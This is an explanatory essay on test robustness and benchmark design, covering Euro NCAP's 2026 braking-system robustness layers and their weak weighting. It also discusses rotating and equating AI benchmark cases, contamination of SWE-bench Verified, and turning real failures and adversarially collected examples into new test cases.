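Before writing the rules, Euro NCAP tried many more variations on four cars, which Palao and colleagues call A to D. In one basic case, an adult dummy ran across the road from the far side. The researchers added a speed bump, a parked car, traffic cones or a stopped car facing the other way. They dressed the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, stopped its legs from moving, added a companion, or hid part of it behind a cyclist. They made the tested car weave by about 20 or 40 centimetres. In the other basic case, the tested car approached a stationary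 car, which the researchers turned by 45, 135 or 180 degrees.

Changes to the target's speed, direction or starting position hurt performance more often than changes to its appearance or surroundings. But some systems that had scored well intervened much less effectively when testers added a parked car to a simple crossing case or placed a few cones along the road. Small changes in the target's angle sometimes had a large effect too.

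The cone test is the clearest example of possible over-design, because the cones leave the pedestrian in plain view. The car has as much time and room to stop as before, so a harder physical task is unlikely to explain the drop. By contrast, a careful human driver would also react later to a half-hidden pedestrian. But even the cone result can't establish whether a manufacturer tuned its software to Euro NCAP's empty track or whether the software would have struggled with cones anyway. Distinguishing between these explanations would require results from a similar test for which the manufacturer had not prepared.

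Palao and colleagues report their results qualitatively, in four bands, according to whether performance got worse in none of the runs, fewer than half, more than half or all. They don't give the number of runs for each combination or the impact speeds, so a reader can't tell a near miss from a serious collision or calculate how uncertain a result is. They call the work exploratory and draw no conclusions from it about cars in general. Their tests of four cars show that a car with a good score can still be fragile in this way, but four cars are too few to show how common the problem is.

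VERDAS, a Swedish research project that helped Euro NCAP develop the pedestrian variations from crash data, also tested whole cars. *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, by Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, reports that the project ran three systems already on the market through both ordinary and modified crossing cases. The paper gives no results from these runs, but refers readers to the project's final report for examples of how the layers affected performance. Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)* lists that report among the project's documents.

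Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured the performance of sensors rather than complete cars in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*. They mounted a camera and a radar on a saloon and recorded how well each detected and located a target car. In darkness, the camera was much worse at detecting the target and judging its distance and speed. When the target was turned, the camera detected it less often beyond 100 metres and misjudged its distance more at closer range. The radar's performance hardly changed. In most of the tests with a crossing car, neither sensor detected it early enough to be useful, because the camera's field of view was too narrow and the test car had a front radar but none at its corners.

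Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by recalibrating the software that decides when to brake, without buying better sensors. This helps keep car prices down, but it also means that the layers mostly test software, which developers can easily adjust to particular cases.

### How little the layers count

A car that earned every point in the standard and extended ranges but none for robustness would still get 54 of the 60 points, or 90 per cent. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car with limited robustness can get a moderate to good rating, and they expect the layers to count for more in future.

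Even less of the score depends on physical tests with a layer. The protocol sorts the layers into two groups. Laboratories routinely test those in the first group, which change how the target moves or how the car is driven. The second group includes rain, darkness, glare, clothing and roadside objects. For these, the manufacturer normally submits its own data from real roads, though Euro NCAP may ask for track tests of some. About two-thirds of the layers that apply across the frontal scenarios belong to the second group. Each layer within a scenario is worth the same, so the layers that laboratories routinely test account for only about 1.7 of the 60 points.

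Euro NCAP has a practical reason to rely on manufacturers' data. Laboratories use standard dummies, but Perez and colleagues point out that sensors are trained to recognise real people and vehicles. If a laboratory changed a dummy's clothes or shape, nobody could be sure that the sensors would still recognise it as a person, and a failure might only mean that the dummy looked strange. Rain and low sun are also hard to reproduce on demand. Even so, Palao and colleagues concede that the programme is not fully independent here and call the arrangement transitional.

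The penalty for claiming too many layers is also weak, whereas wrong predictions in the standard range can lose a car many points. If a laboratory runs three standard-range cells and only one matches its prediction, the car keeps a third of its standard-range points for that scenario, or none if the manufacturer had not supported its predictions with simulations. A car that fails a layer loses only the points for that layer, unless it fails the same layer again elsewhere. In the scenario with the braking car, nine layers share 0.2 points and a laboratory can choose from three of them. A manufacturer that claimed all three for a car that could handle only two would be caught one time in three, and would then lose about 0.02 points that it had not earned. Both the penalty and the chance of a check are small, so under Lazear's model manufacturers have little reason to prepare for every layer.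 They may still do so for the sake of their customers or because they expect stricter tests in 2029.

### Tuning to the published variations

Even if the layers counted for more, manufacturers would know what to expect. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes the changes to the scene in detail. For an adult walking out from the near side there are nine arrangements of roadside objects:

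- a dark SUV parked beyond the pedestrian's path
- a second pedestrian standing still
- an electrical cabinet or a rubbish bin
- a street-light pole 23 cm thick
- a traffic-light pole 12 cm thick
- a traffic-sign pole 7 cm thick
- two parked bicycles
- four bollards in a row
- low signs on both sides of the road

Most of the objects stand 2.5 metres from the middle of the car's path and 1 to 1.5 metres in front of the pedestrian's path. Anyone with a test track and a few props can set up all nine. The changes in movement are just as precise, so a manufacturer could practise with pedestrians moving at 3, 5 and 8 km/h without ever trying 6 km/h.

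Manufacturers also had this information early. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2025), the first edition of the protocol, came out in March 2025, ten months before the tests began, and included an appendix on the robustness layers. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2025) followed in October. That edition covered only hidden pedestrians, but by July 2026 the list also included a cyclist who comes out from behind a wall.

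Some manufacturers knew even sooner, because they helped to design the variations. SAFER's *VERDAS* lists Volvo Cars and Toyota among the project's partners, along with the suppliers Zenseact and Aptiv, two insurers and the Swedish Transport Administration. Palao and colleagues say that manufacturers also sat on the working group that spent three years on the new rules. Manufacturers' engineers know which variations occur on real roads and which would only produce false alarms, so the tests would probably have been worse without their help. But manufacturers that help write a test get extra time to prepare for it, as do the teams that propose benchmarks for VNN-COMP.

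Preparing for a list like this isn't necessarily harmful. A developer would need hundreds of fixes to deal separately with every combination of nine arrangements, five impact positions, several walking speeds, and day or night. Building a detector that reliably picks out pedestrians among street furniture may well be less work, and it would also help with objects that are not on the list. This argument gets stronger as the number of variations grows. It is weakest for layers with only two or three values, such as the pedestrian's speed, because a developer can tune for each value in turn.

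Euro NCAP could make this kind of tuning harder by publishing a range of walking speeds, from 3 to 8 km/h, and drawing a speed from it for each car. Manufacturers could still submit predictions for the whole range. Two cars might then face pedestrians walking at different speeds, but Euro NCAP already draws different cells from the grid for different cars.

### Why Euro NCAP is moving slowly

Palao and colleagues give repeatability as one reason for starting small. Different laboratories have to get the same result from the same car, and the early research included variations that nobody could yet reproduce well enough. The workload is another. By the protocol's numbers, the frontal scenarios alone can require up to about 130 randomly selected track tests per car, before any repeats, and Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025. AB Dynamics' *Five lessons from the first six months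 of Euro NCAP 2026* reports that the higher speeds require more distance, preparation and time, which adds to the pressure on test tracks. AB Dynamics sells test equipment, so it benefits from demanding tests, but the claim is plausible.

Under the protocol, laboratories do not routinely run head-on cases or cases in which the car in front travels at more than 100 km/h before braking, because a collision could damage the equipment or injure someone. Manufacturers must supply simulations or results from their own tracks for a random selection of these cases, and Euro NCAP may test any of them itself.

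Palao and colleagues also want to give manufacturers a predictable timetable. A company needs years to redesign a system, and it can use the results from 2026 to 2028 to prepare for the stricter tests of 2029. This is a reasonable argument for introducing the layers gradually, but a less convincing one for publishing every value in advance, because a manufacturer can plan just as well for a range of values as for a list.

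The current tests also change only one detail at a time. A laboratory never combines a fast pedestrian with a row of bollards and a distracted driver, though all three can occur together on a real street. Petersson and colleagues note that this limits how many of the mechanisms behind real crashes the tests can cover. Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance 2 (VERDAS 2)* describes a second project, which finished in October 2026 and developed variations for cyclists. Some of these are already in the 2026 protocol and others are planned for 2029. Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance 3 (VERDAS 3)* describes a third project, due to run until the end of 2027, which starts from the view that the 2026 tests still lack relevant accident scenarios.

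### The first ratings

According to Just Auto, many manufacturers avoided the new tests at first by rushing to have cars tested under the 2025 rules, so that they could keep five stars for longer before facing a retest. *2026 Audi Q3 gets five-star ANCAP score*, a news report on ratings from Euro NCAP's Australasian partner, notes that the ratings for the Q3, the Audi A3 and the Cupra Leon were all based on tests from 2025. At that point, neither ANCAP nor Euro NCAP had announced any crash-test results under the 2026 criteria. A buyer comparing two five-star cars in 2026 therefore has to check which year's rules applied to each. Just Auto adds that cars tested under the new rules can still get five stars with slightly lower scores than before.

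A star rating would show little about over-design in any case, because the robustness points are a small part of the total. The laboratories' records would be more useful. Whenever a car fails a test with a layer, the laboratory runs the same cell again without the layer, which gives two results for the same car with only one detail changed. If Euro NCAP published these pairs, along with the tests that cars passed with a layer, outsiders could see which cars depend on the standard conditions and by how much.

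## Replacing test cases on a schedule while keeping scores comparable

Rotation means replacing some test cases on a schedule. This makes scores from different years hard to compare, as with Euro NCAP's stars. Exam boards have worked on this problem for decades, and researchers now apply the boards' methods to language models.

### What a rotating test needs

A committee that rotates its cases should settle four things in advance:

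1. The pool. The committee keeps more secret cases than one test needs. For each case it records the date, every use and everyone who has seen it.
2. The release rule, which says when a new case enters use. Developers must have submitted their systems before that date.
3. The retirement rule. A case leaves after a set time or number of uses. It leaves at once if it leaks, proves faulty or has become so easy that every system passes it.
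4. Publication. The committee publishes each retired case with its answer and past results, and never uses it for a score again.

Publishing retired test cases lets outsiders check whether earlier verdicts were fair and gives every developer the same material to learn from. The committee should write the retirement rule before it sees any results. Otherwise it could drop cases on which a company it favours scores badly.

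### How fast to replace cases

The right pace for replacing cases depends partly on how quickly they leak. Suppose a test has 1,200 secret cases, and 2 per cent of those still secret leak each month. Suppose also that a system would pass 80 per cent of the cases if none had leaked, but passes every leaked case. If a fraction L of the cases has leaked, the system's score is too high by 20 × L percentage points.

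| Replacement schedule | New cases a year | How far the score is too high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.3 points after one year, 10.3 after three |
| All 1,200 every January | 1,200 | Rises from 0 to 4.3 points during the year |
| 100 a month, oldest first | 1,200 | About 2.1 points all year |
| 300 a month, oldest first | 3,600 | About 0.6 points all year |

Replacing 100 of the 1,200 test cases each month uses the same number of new cases a year as replacing all of them each January, but it keeps the score inflation from tuning to known cases about the same every month. A system tested in December then has no advantage over one tested in January.

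Leaked test cases do no harm until a developer has used them to build a system. A carmaker may take years to do that, but language-model developers are much faster. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only a month after GPT-5.1. If test cases are public from the start, only models whose training ended before publication are certain not to have been trained on them.

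Cost is a reason to replace fewer cases. At a hypothetical $500 a case, replacing 100 a month would cost $600,000 a year, and replacing 300 would cost $1.8 million. Checking cases can take as much work as writing them. For SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500, which works out to about ten reviews for each task kept.

### Tests that refresh themselves

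Several language-model tests keep costs down by collecting new material automatically. Yang and colleagues list LiveBench and LiveCodeBench among those that update monthly or weekly. Colin White and colleagues introduced LiveBench in 2024 and aimed to replace all its questions about every six months. It draws them from recent sources such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. LiveCodeBench, by Naman Jain and colleagues, collects problems from programming-contest sites and records when each was published.

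Those dates let anyone compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training ended. Jain and colleagues found that a model from the company DeepSeek did far worse on problems that the site LeetCode published from September 2023 onwards than on older ones. The GPT-4 models then available scored fairly evenly over the same months, so harder problems are unlikely to explain the drop. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) cites similar evidence from other code and mathematics problems.

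Tan and colleagues' own test has no questions at all. For each evaluation they collect newly published text, such as fiction, news, scientific papers and computer code, and measure how well a model predicts it. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a word to which it gives a probability of one half takes one bit to store, while a word with a probability of one eighth takes three. The score is the compression rate:

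compression rate = 100 × (bits the model needs) / (8 × size of the text in bytes).

A lower score is better, and 10 per cent means that the text would shrink to a tenth of its size. The July 2026 edition has 500 samples in each of 14 categories. Google's Gemma-4-31B reached 6.00 per cent and Meta's Llama-2-13b, from 2023, reached 7.23 per cent. Tan and colleagues ran all 80 models, old and new, on the same new text, so the scores can be compared without statistical adjustment, although recent models have an advantage because their training data includes more recent names and events.

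The test's name overstates what it can do. Tan and colleagues concede that new text may contain copies of older text, that developers don't always disclose when training ended, and that the risk of models having trained on the test text grows as each edition ages. The test also suits only base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. How well models compress technical text correlates strongly with their scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam (a rank correlation of −0.88 over the 80 models), but larger models tend to do better at both.

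DBench-Bio, a test by Yang and colleagues, writes its questions automatically. Each month a program collects abstracts of biology papers from leading journals, using only papers that appeared after the tested model's release. A language model turns each abstract into one question and answer. A language model then scores every pair from 1 to 5 for relevance, clarity and whether it covers the paper's main finding, and discards all but the best. Three biologists assessed 200 pairs, and their judgements agreed well enough with the model's for the model to replace the biologists. The program dates each paper by the day it entered PubMed, a database of medical research. That is stricter than using the journal's official date, but many biologists post drafts online months earlier, so the finding could still have been in the tested model's training data.

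*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) describes two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, that continually gather new tasks from public software projects. Getting each old project to run used to be the slowest part of the work. In SWE-bench-Live, an AI agent does this by reading the documentation, then trying and correcting commands until the program starts.

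### SWE-bench Verified, a test kept too long

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model the code of a real program and a description of a fault in it. The model must fix the fault, and hidden tests check the fix. The 2,294 tasks come from 12 public Python projects, where human programmers had already solved them. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 of these tasks, and it became a standard measure that companies reported with each new model.

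OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty tests. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. Most often, the tests required a detail that the task didn't mention, such as a function name, and rejected correct solutions that lacked it. Other tests checked for features that were not part of the task.

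The other reason is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorised. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the exact change the human programmer had made.

These two faults make each other worse, since a model that has memorised the original solution can also reproduce the unmentioned details. The audit implies that about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the test, are faulty. Yet *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, listed a score of 97 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on 1 September. If Vals AI ran all 500 tasks with the original tests, Opus 5 failed only 15 and must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Memorisation probably explains many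 of these passes, though lucky guesses or repaired tests may explain some.

It would have helped to set in advance a date or a level of contamination at which to retire the test. The solutions were on the internet before the test existed, so every model trained afterwards could have been trained on them. OpenAI abandoned the test after the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. It had also written the test and competed on it, which is a good reason to let a committee decide when to retire a test. Outsiders can check much of the evidence because the tasks are public.

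The replacement OpenAI recommended, SWE-bench Pro, did not last either. Its public part has 731 tasks, and the best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit, in which an automated review confirmed faults in 200 of the tasks and human engineers found faults in 249. OpenAI therefore estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests rejected correct work, and others accepted incomplete work. Introducing new cases faster doesn't help if nobody checks them properly.

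Vals AI has archived SWE-bench Verified because scores are close to the maximum. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, having earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent. Scores from different dates can stop being comparable even when no test case has changed. In February 2026 Epoch AI gave models better tools and a larger working allowance, and their scores on the same tasks rose significantly. It re-tested the most important models and hides older results by default.

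### Equating two versions

Equating is a statistical adjustment that makes scores from different versions of a test comparable. Usually, some cases, called anchor cases, are kept in both versions. Scores on the anchor cases show whether the systems have improved, and scores on the remaining cases then show whether the test has become harder.

The simplest model for this is the Rasch model, which exam boards have long used and which Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) applies to language models. It gives every system an ability and every case a difficulty on one scale. The probability that a system passes a case is

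P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A system whose ability equals a test case's difficulty passes it half the time. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, it passes 73 per cent of the time, and at two units higher, 88 per cent. The pass rate depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the examiner can set zero anywhere on the scale.

Suppose each version of a test has 500 cases, of which 100 are anchors, and every case in the 2026 version has difficulty 0.

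| | 100 anchor cases | 400 other cases | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X, 2026 version | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| System Y, 2027 version | 73% | 50% | 55% |

System Y looks much worse. The equating runs as follows:

1. X passes 73 per cent of cases with difficulty 0, so its ability is 1.
2. Y passes 73 per cent of the same anchors, so its ability is also 1.
3. Y passes only half of the 400 new cases, so their difficulty must equal its ability, which is 1.
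4. A later system, Z, takes only the new cases and passes 73 per cent. Its ability is one unit above their difficulty, or 2, so it would have passed 88 per cent of the 2026 version.

X and Y are equally good, and the 2027 version is harder. This result is approximate, because with 100 anchors the estimate of Y's ability has a margin of about 0.45 either way. Y might have scored anywhere from 63 to 81 per cent on the full 2026 version. Using more anchors narrows this range, and testing more systems on both the anchors and the new cases gives a better estimate of how hard the new cases are.

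The Rasch model also assumes that a case is equally hard for all systems of the same ability. That is doubtful if one company trains its systems mainly for programming and another for images.

### When the anchors leak

Anchor cases stay in use longest, so they are the most likely to leak. Suppose developers have seen them by 2027. Y's ability is still 1, but it now passes 88 per cent of the anchors, so the examiner concludes that its ability is 2. Since Y passes only half of the new cases, the examiner also concludes that their difficulty is 2, when it is really 1.

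Every system tested on the 2027 version now gets an ability estimate one unit too high. A new system that was not tuned to the old cases and passes half the new ones has an ability of 1, but the examiner estimates it as 2 and reports an equivalent 2026 score of 88 per cent, when the correct figure is 73. Jurich, DeMars and Goodman (2012), in *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating*, found this effect in simulated exams, where cheating raised the equated scores of everyone who took the compromised version, including honest candidates. In an AI benchmark, the inflated scores would look like industry-wide progress.

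Exam boards watch for questions that suddenly become easier. Measurement Research Associates compared the share of candidates who answered reused questions correctly in consecutive exams. It considers that leaks are probably not helping individual candidates if the rise is less than 10 per cent, and most of the reused questions in all five exams it studied stayed below that level. Scores can also rise because the candidates are better, so it is safer to compare each reused question with the others. If 19 reused questions become slightly easier and the twentieth goes from 40 to 90 per cent correct, the twentieth has probably leaked.

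The examiner can then leave the suspicious anchor out of the calculation. Clauser (2015), in work for the American Board of Internal Medicine, notes that there are many ways to measure how far an anchor has drifted, but none gives an objective cut-off for removing it. Removing too many anchors can also leave a set that no longer resembles the rest of the test. Where question theft can't be prevented, as in some computing certificates, *Extending Differential Person and Item Functioning* (2017) repeats the advice to find exposed questions and replace them before their statistics have shifted much.

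Comparing anchors with each other won't reveal a leak if they all leak together, because every anchor will seem easier, just as it would if the systems had improved.

Alpine Testing Solutions' *Item Pool Security* (2017) describes Canada's written dental exam, which has 300 multiple-choice questions and is held three times a year. Each sitting uses two to four scrambled versions, and anchors link the results to a pass mark set in 2008. Candidates were trying to reconstruct the exam from memory, so the board published about 7,000 questions without the answers to give everyone the same access, as *Evaluating the Impact of an Intentional Item Release* (Buckendahl, Smith and Gerrow, 2017) describes. This remedy would not carry over to language models, because a model can absorb 7,000 questions in moments, whereas a student who works through them learns a good deal of dentistry.

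### Old systems as anchors

Because a stored copy of an AI system does not change, examiners can run last year's systems on this year's cases and do without anchor cases. Exam boards cannot do this, because candidates learn between sittings. If the stored copy of X, with its known ability of 1, passes half of the new cases, their difficulty is 1. The new cases cannot have influenced X, because they did not exist when its developer finished it. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links separate parts of a large benchmark by running the same models on all of them, and notes that having every candidate answer every question is rarely feasible with people.

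Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used overlapping models to put 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. Their formula is close to Rasch's:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (capability − difficulty))),

where α is larger if the tasks in a benchmark are all about equally hard. They had 1,324 scores, only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but enough models had taken several benchmarks to connect them. On the resulting scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year. No single benchmark could show this, since an easy one can't separate the best models and a hard one can't separate the weak ones.

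A single number hides differences between companies. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted, and several did worse than predicted on a test with images. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated on programming. Contamination could produce the same pattern, and the formula can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

Stored systems also become less useful with age, because after a few years an old model fails every new case, which shows only that the cases are hard. Companies withdraw old models from sale, so a committee would need the right to keep copies. It would also have to add newer systems each year, so that every version of the test has some that neither pass nor fail everything. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds a similar chain of overlapping systems from published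 results. The chain includes the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has scores on 17 measures spanning 2024 to 2026.

### Anchor cases in AI benchmarks

Other researchers keep some questions as anchors while adding new datasets to a benchmark. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains* (2026), first estimate the difficulty of the original questions from the answers of many reference models, and choose 100 varied questions as anchors. When they add a dataset, they estimate the difficulty of its questions but leave the old anchors' estimates unchanged, so earlier results still stand. A new model then answers only the anchors. In tests with about 400 models, the method used these answers to predict scores on the full datasets to within 2 to 3 percentage points.

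The anchors need to include both easy and hard questions. When Habba and colleagues used the 100 questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, the errors were much larger. On one of their two collections, the method also needed about 100 reference models to work reliably, too many for a committee that certifies ten systems a year. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises this as a general problem, since exam statistics assume many candidates and few questions, while AI benchmarks have few models and very many questions.

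Habba and colleagues simulated the passage of time by adding existing datasets in random order. Their anchors did not have years to leak between steps, so the small errors are little evidence of how well permanent anchors would hold up in use. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks quality-adjusted prices for AI services, checks its anchor benchmarks more carefully. It tests them for drift, then repeats the calculation with a different set to see whether contamination could have changed the result. A committee could do the same with two separate sets of anchor cases. If the two sets give different estimates of how much systems have improved, at least one set is no longer reliable.

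### Encoding the test instead of replacing it

In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues object to constantly renewing tests because it takes a lot of work, new questions soon end up in training data, and a changing test prevents stable measurement over many years. They would rather publish one lasting test in a form that models can answer but not learn from.

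A language model converts each word of a question into long lists of numbers, then needs only some of those numbers to write its answer, whereas training on the question requires the words themselves. Al-Lawati and colleagues therefore propose that the test-maker publish the needed numbers in place of the question, with the correct answer in plain text. Different models use different numbers, so the test-maker would encode the questions with one or more widely used models, and developers would translate the numbers for their own. The files are large, about 50 gigabytes for 100,000 words or word parts on one older model, but they estimate that compression could cut this to 350 megabytes.

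The encoding must keep anyone from recovering the question, but a model must respond to the encoded version as it would to the original. These requirements conflict, because a model that responds in the same way should also be able to obey an instruction to repeat the question. Al-Lawati and colleagues discuss other attacks that recover text from such numbers, and argue that these work less well on newer designs and that test-makers could add noise. Their position paper draws on experiments with related techniques, so nobody yet knows how well a complete system would resist attack.

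Even a perfect encoding would not prevent adaptive overfitting, because developers could score as many versions as they liked against the published answers. It would also preserve any faulty questions. According to the paper itself, encoding doesn't suit conversations or tasks in which a model acts and sees the results, which are a growing part of AI testing. It also can't be used to test a braking system on a track. The objection to renewal is partly right, since every equating step adds some error and the errors build up over the years. But stored systems and well-guarded anchors can keep scores comparable as the test changes, at least over a few years.

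### Fixed tests for methods, changing tests for models

A simpler compromise is to use fixed tests to compare methods and changing ones to judge new models. A researcher comparing two training methods can apply both to the same starting model. Any leaked cases that model has seen inflate both scores, and much of that inflation cancels out in the comparison. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that contamination can raise scores without changing the ranking.

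An approval authority has to judge one finished model with an unknown history, so it needs rotating test cases. The compromise suits both groups better than a single encoded test, and it requires no new technology.

The fixed half also has limits. On a contaminated test, a method that happens to bring out what a model has memorised will score higher without being better. Fixed tests also become less useful over time. The best model scores 97 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which leaves only three points for distinguishing between two methods, and about a sixth of the benchmark's tasks are faulty.

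## Turning detected failures into new test cases

A committee that rotates its test cases needs a steady supply of new ones, and failures in real use are an obvious source. Nobody can dismiss these cases as unrealistic, because they have already happened. But a single failure covers only one point in the domain, and the developer of the system that failed will soon know every detail of the case.

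### From one failure to a family of cases

The committee can turn a failure into test cases in six steps:

1. **Report.** Whoever notices the failure records what the system did, which version was running and as much as possible about the surroundings. Near misses are worth recording too.
2. **Reconstruct.** The examiner rebuilds the situation on a track or in simulation and checks that the same version fails again.
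3. **Find the details that mattered.** The examiner changes one detail at a time and repeats the run. If the car stops once a parked van is gone, the van mattered. Some details matter only in combination, so the examiner should also try changing a few together.
4. **Widen.** Each detail that mattered becomes a parameter with a range, which turns the incident into a scenario.
5. **Check realism.** The examiner removes combinations that can't occur or that no system could handle, and estimates how often the rest occur.
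6. **Draw new cases.** The developer gets some of them to work on, and the examiner holds back the others to check the repair.

If the authority stops after the second step and only adds the incident to the suite, the developer can pass the new test without fixing most of the failures. Suppose the invented car with four stored trigger times hits a pedestrian at 45 km/h, and the authority adds 45 km/h to its list. The developer can store a fifth trigger time, 0.83 seconds, and the car will pass. But it will still hit the dummy at speeds just above 43 km/h and again from about 48 km/h, and the share of speeds between 20 and 50 km/h at which it fails will only have dropped from 70 to 60 per cent.

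If the examiner widens the incident to all speeds from 40 to 50 km/h, the patched car fails at 40 per cent of them. If ten held-back cases are drawn at random from that range, the chance that the patched car fails at least one is more than 99 per cent. If the developer instead calculated the trigger time from the speed, the car would pass all ten. After a failed attempt, the examiner should draw ten new cases, because the developer has learned something about the old ones.

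The held-back cases should include some in which the right response is to do nothing. Otherwise a developer could fix a car's failure to brake for a pedestrian by making it brake for shadows as well.

### The crash files behind Euro NCAP's pedestrian variations

The roadside poles, bollards and electrical cabinets in Euro NCAP's 2026 tests came from a study of this kind. Petersson and colleagues first asked which type of pedestrian crash to concentrate on, and found that the most common was the straight crossing, in which the pedestrian walks or runs straight across the path of a car driving straight ahead.

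| Source | Crashes | Straight crossings, all crashes | Moderate to severe injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German in-depth study, as collected | 2,696 | 69% | 73% | 82% |
| German in-depth study, weighted to match police records | 1,975 | 52% | 57% | 63% |
| Swedish insurance claims | 1,573 | 53% | 61% | 68% |
| Swedish database of fatal crashes | 79 | – | – | 71% |

The paper summarises these figures as 52 to 69 per cent of crashes and 63 to 82 per cent of deaths. The top of both ranges comes from the unweighted German data, which over-represent straight crossings. Without that row, the sources agree closely on about half of all crashes and roughly two-thirds of deaths.

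Crash statistics rarely record what stood at the roadside, so the researchers went through individual case files. They used site photographs, police and insurance records, road databases and maps, and for some cases they measured the distance from the point of collision to nearby objects. For 33 crashes they had images from the car's camera. The paper's summary table covers 140 cases from six sources, though the text gives higher numbers for two of those sources.

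Across the six sources, 124 of the 140 cases had poles, fences, bollards or similar objects near the pedestrian. Only the other 16 resembled the uncluttered scene of a standard test. Something blocked the view in 67 cases, most often a moving or stopped vehicle (32 cases) or a parked one (12). The three pole thicknesses in Euro NCAP's list are the ones the researchers found at crash sites.

They also recorded more than 11,000 pedestrians in ordinary traffic at a crossing in Norway and another in Stockholm. Many at the Norwegian site took a shortcut, stepping into the road well outside the painted lines and heading diagonally for the middle. In Stockholm, people sped up just before stepping off the kerb, unlike pedestrians in typical test cases.

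The project turned these findings into tests by adding one object at a time, such as a row of bollards or a signpost on a traffic island, to an existing Euro NCAP case. The researchers chose variations that a track could reproduce reliably, which left out some common situations. They note that existing protocols don't cover pedestrians who emerge from between vehicles on the opposite side of the road.

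The files support the claim that real crash scenes are cluttered, but they can't show that clutter caused any of the crashes. Poles stand beside most crossings, including those where nobody gets hurt, and the study has no comparison group of crossings without crashes. Most of the files may not describe braking-system failures, because only 52 of the 140 cases came from samples restricted to cars with a system for detecting pedestrians or cyclists. The researchers did not pick the cases at random, and they say their aim was to find possible factors for later work to check. Proof that clutter affects a braking system has to come from track tests, where Euro NCAP's cones made some cars perform worse.

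### Monitoring vehicles after approval

Crash files reach researchers years late, and they seldom contain what the car's sensors detected. Approval schemes for automated vehicles therefore ask manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after sale. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events to the authorities and to report regularly on how the vehicles perform in use.

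The UN's guidelines on assessing automated driving go further in linking these reports to tests. They combine simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring in service, supported by a shared catalogue of scenarios. One stated purpose of the monitoring is to add important new situations to that catalogue. The French transport ministry's scenario method for automated transport services uses a similar feedback loop. Engineers derive scenarios from crash records, recorded driving and an analysis of the system, and add more from experience in service.

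A manufacturer that reports a failure will know the resulting scenario before its rivals do. It may also hesitate to report a failure if doing so leads to a harder test for its own cars. The committee can reduce both problems by expanding every reported failure into a range of scenarios before using it, drawing new cases for each manufacturer, and making reporting compulsory. The committee still depends on the manufacturer to notice the failure and describe it accurately.

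### People paid to find failures

Waiting for failures is slow, and with a braking system it is dangerous. Language researchers have instead paid people to provoke failures. An early example is *Adversarial NLI* (2019), by Yixin Nie and colleagues. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators were given a passage and a target answer, and tried to write a sentence that a model would classify wrongly but another person would classify correctly. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the data collected so far, and the annotators tried to fool that one.

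Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this into a public website, *Dynabench*, with four tasks: inference, question answering, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. They report that models which scored above 90 per cent on older inference tests could not exceed 50 per cent on the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI*. Those models are now outdated, but any committee collecting failures would meet the same problems as the organisers.

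A checked example for *Adversarial NLI* cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets. The cost tends to rise as models improve, because more attempts to fool them fail. In the later rounds, fewer than one attempt in ten produced a confirmed error.

Annotators can also fit their examples too closely to one model's weaknesses, so Kiela and colleagues suggest targeting several models of different designs. They also warn that later models may forget what earlier ones learned, and advise testing on every past round, not just the newest, along with good fixed tests.

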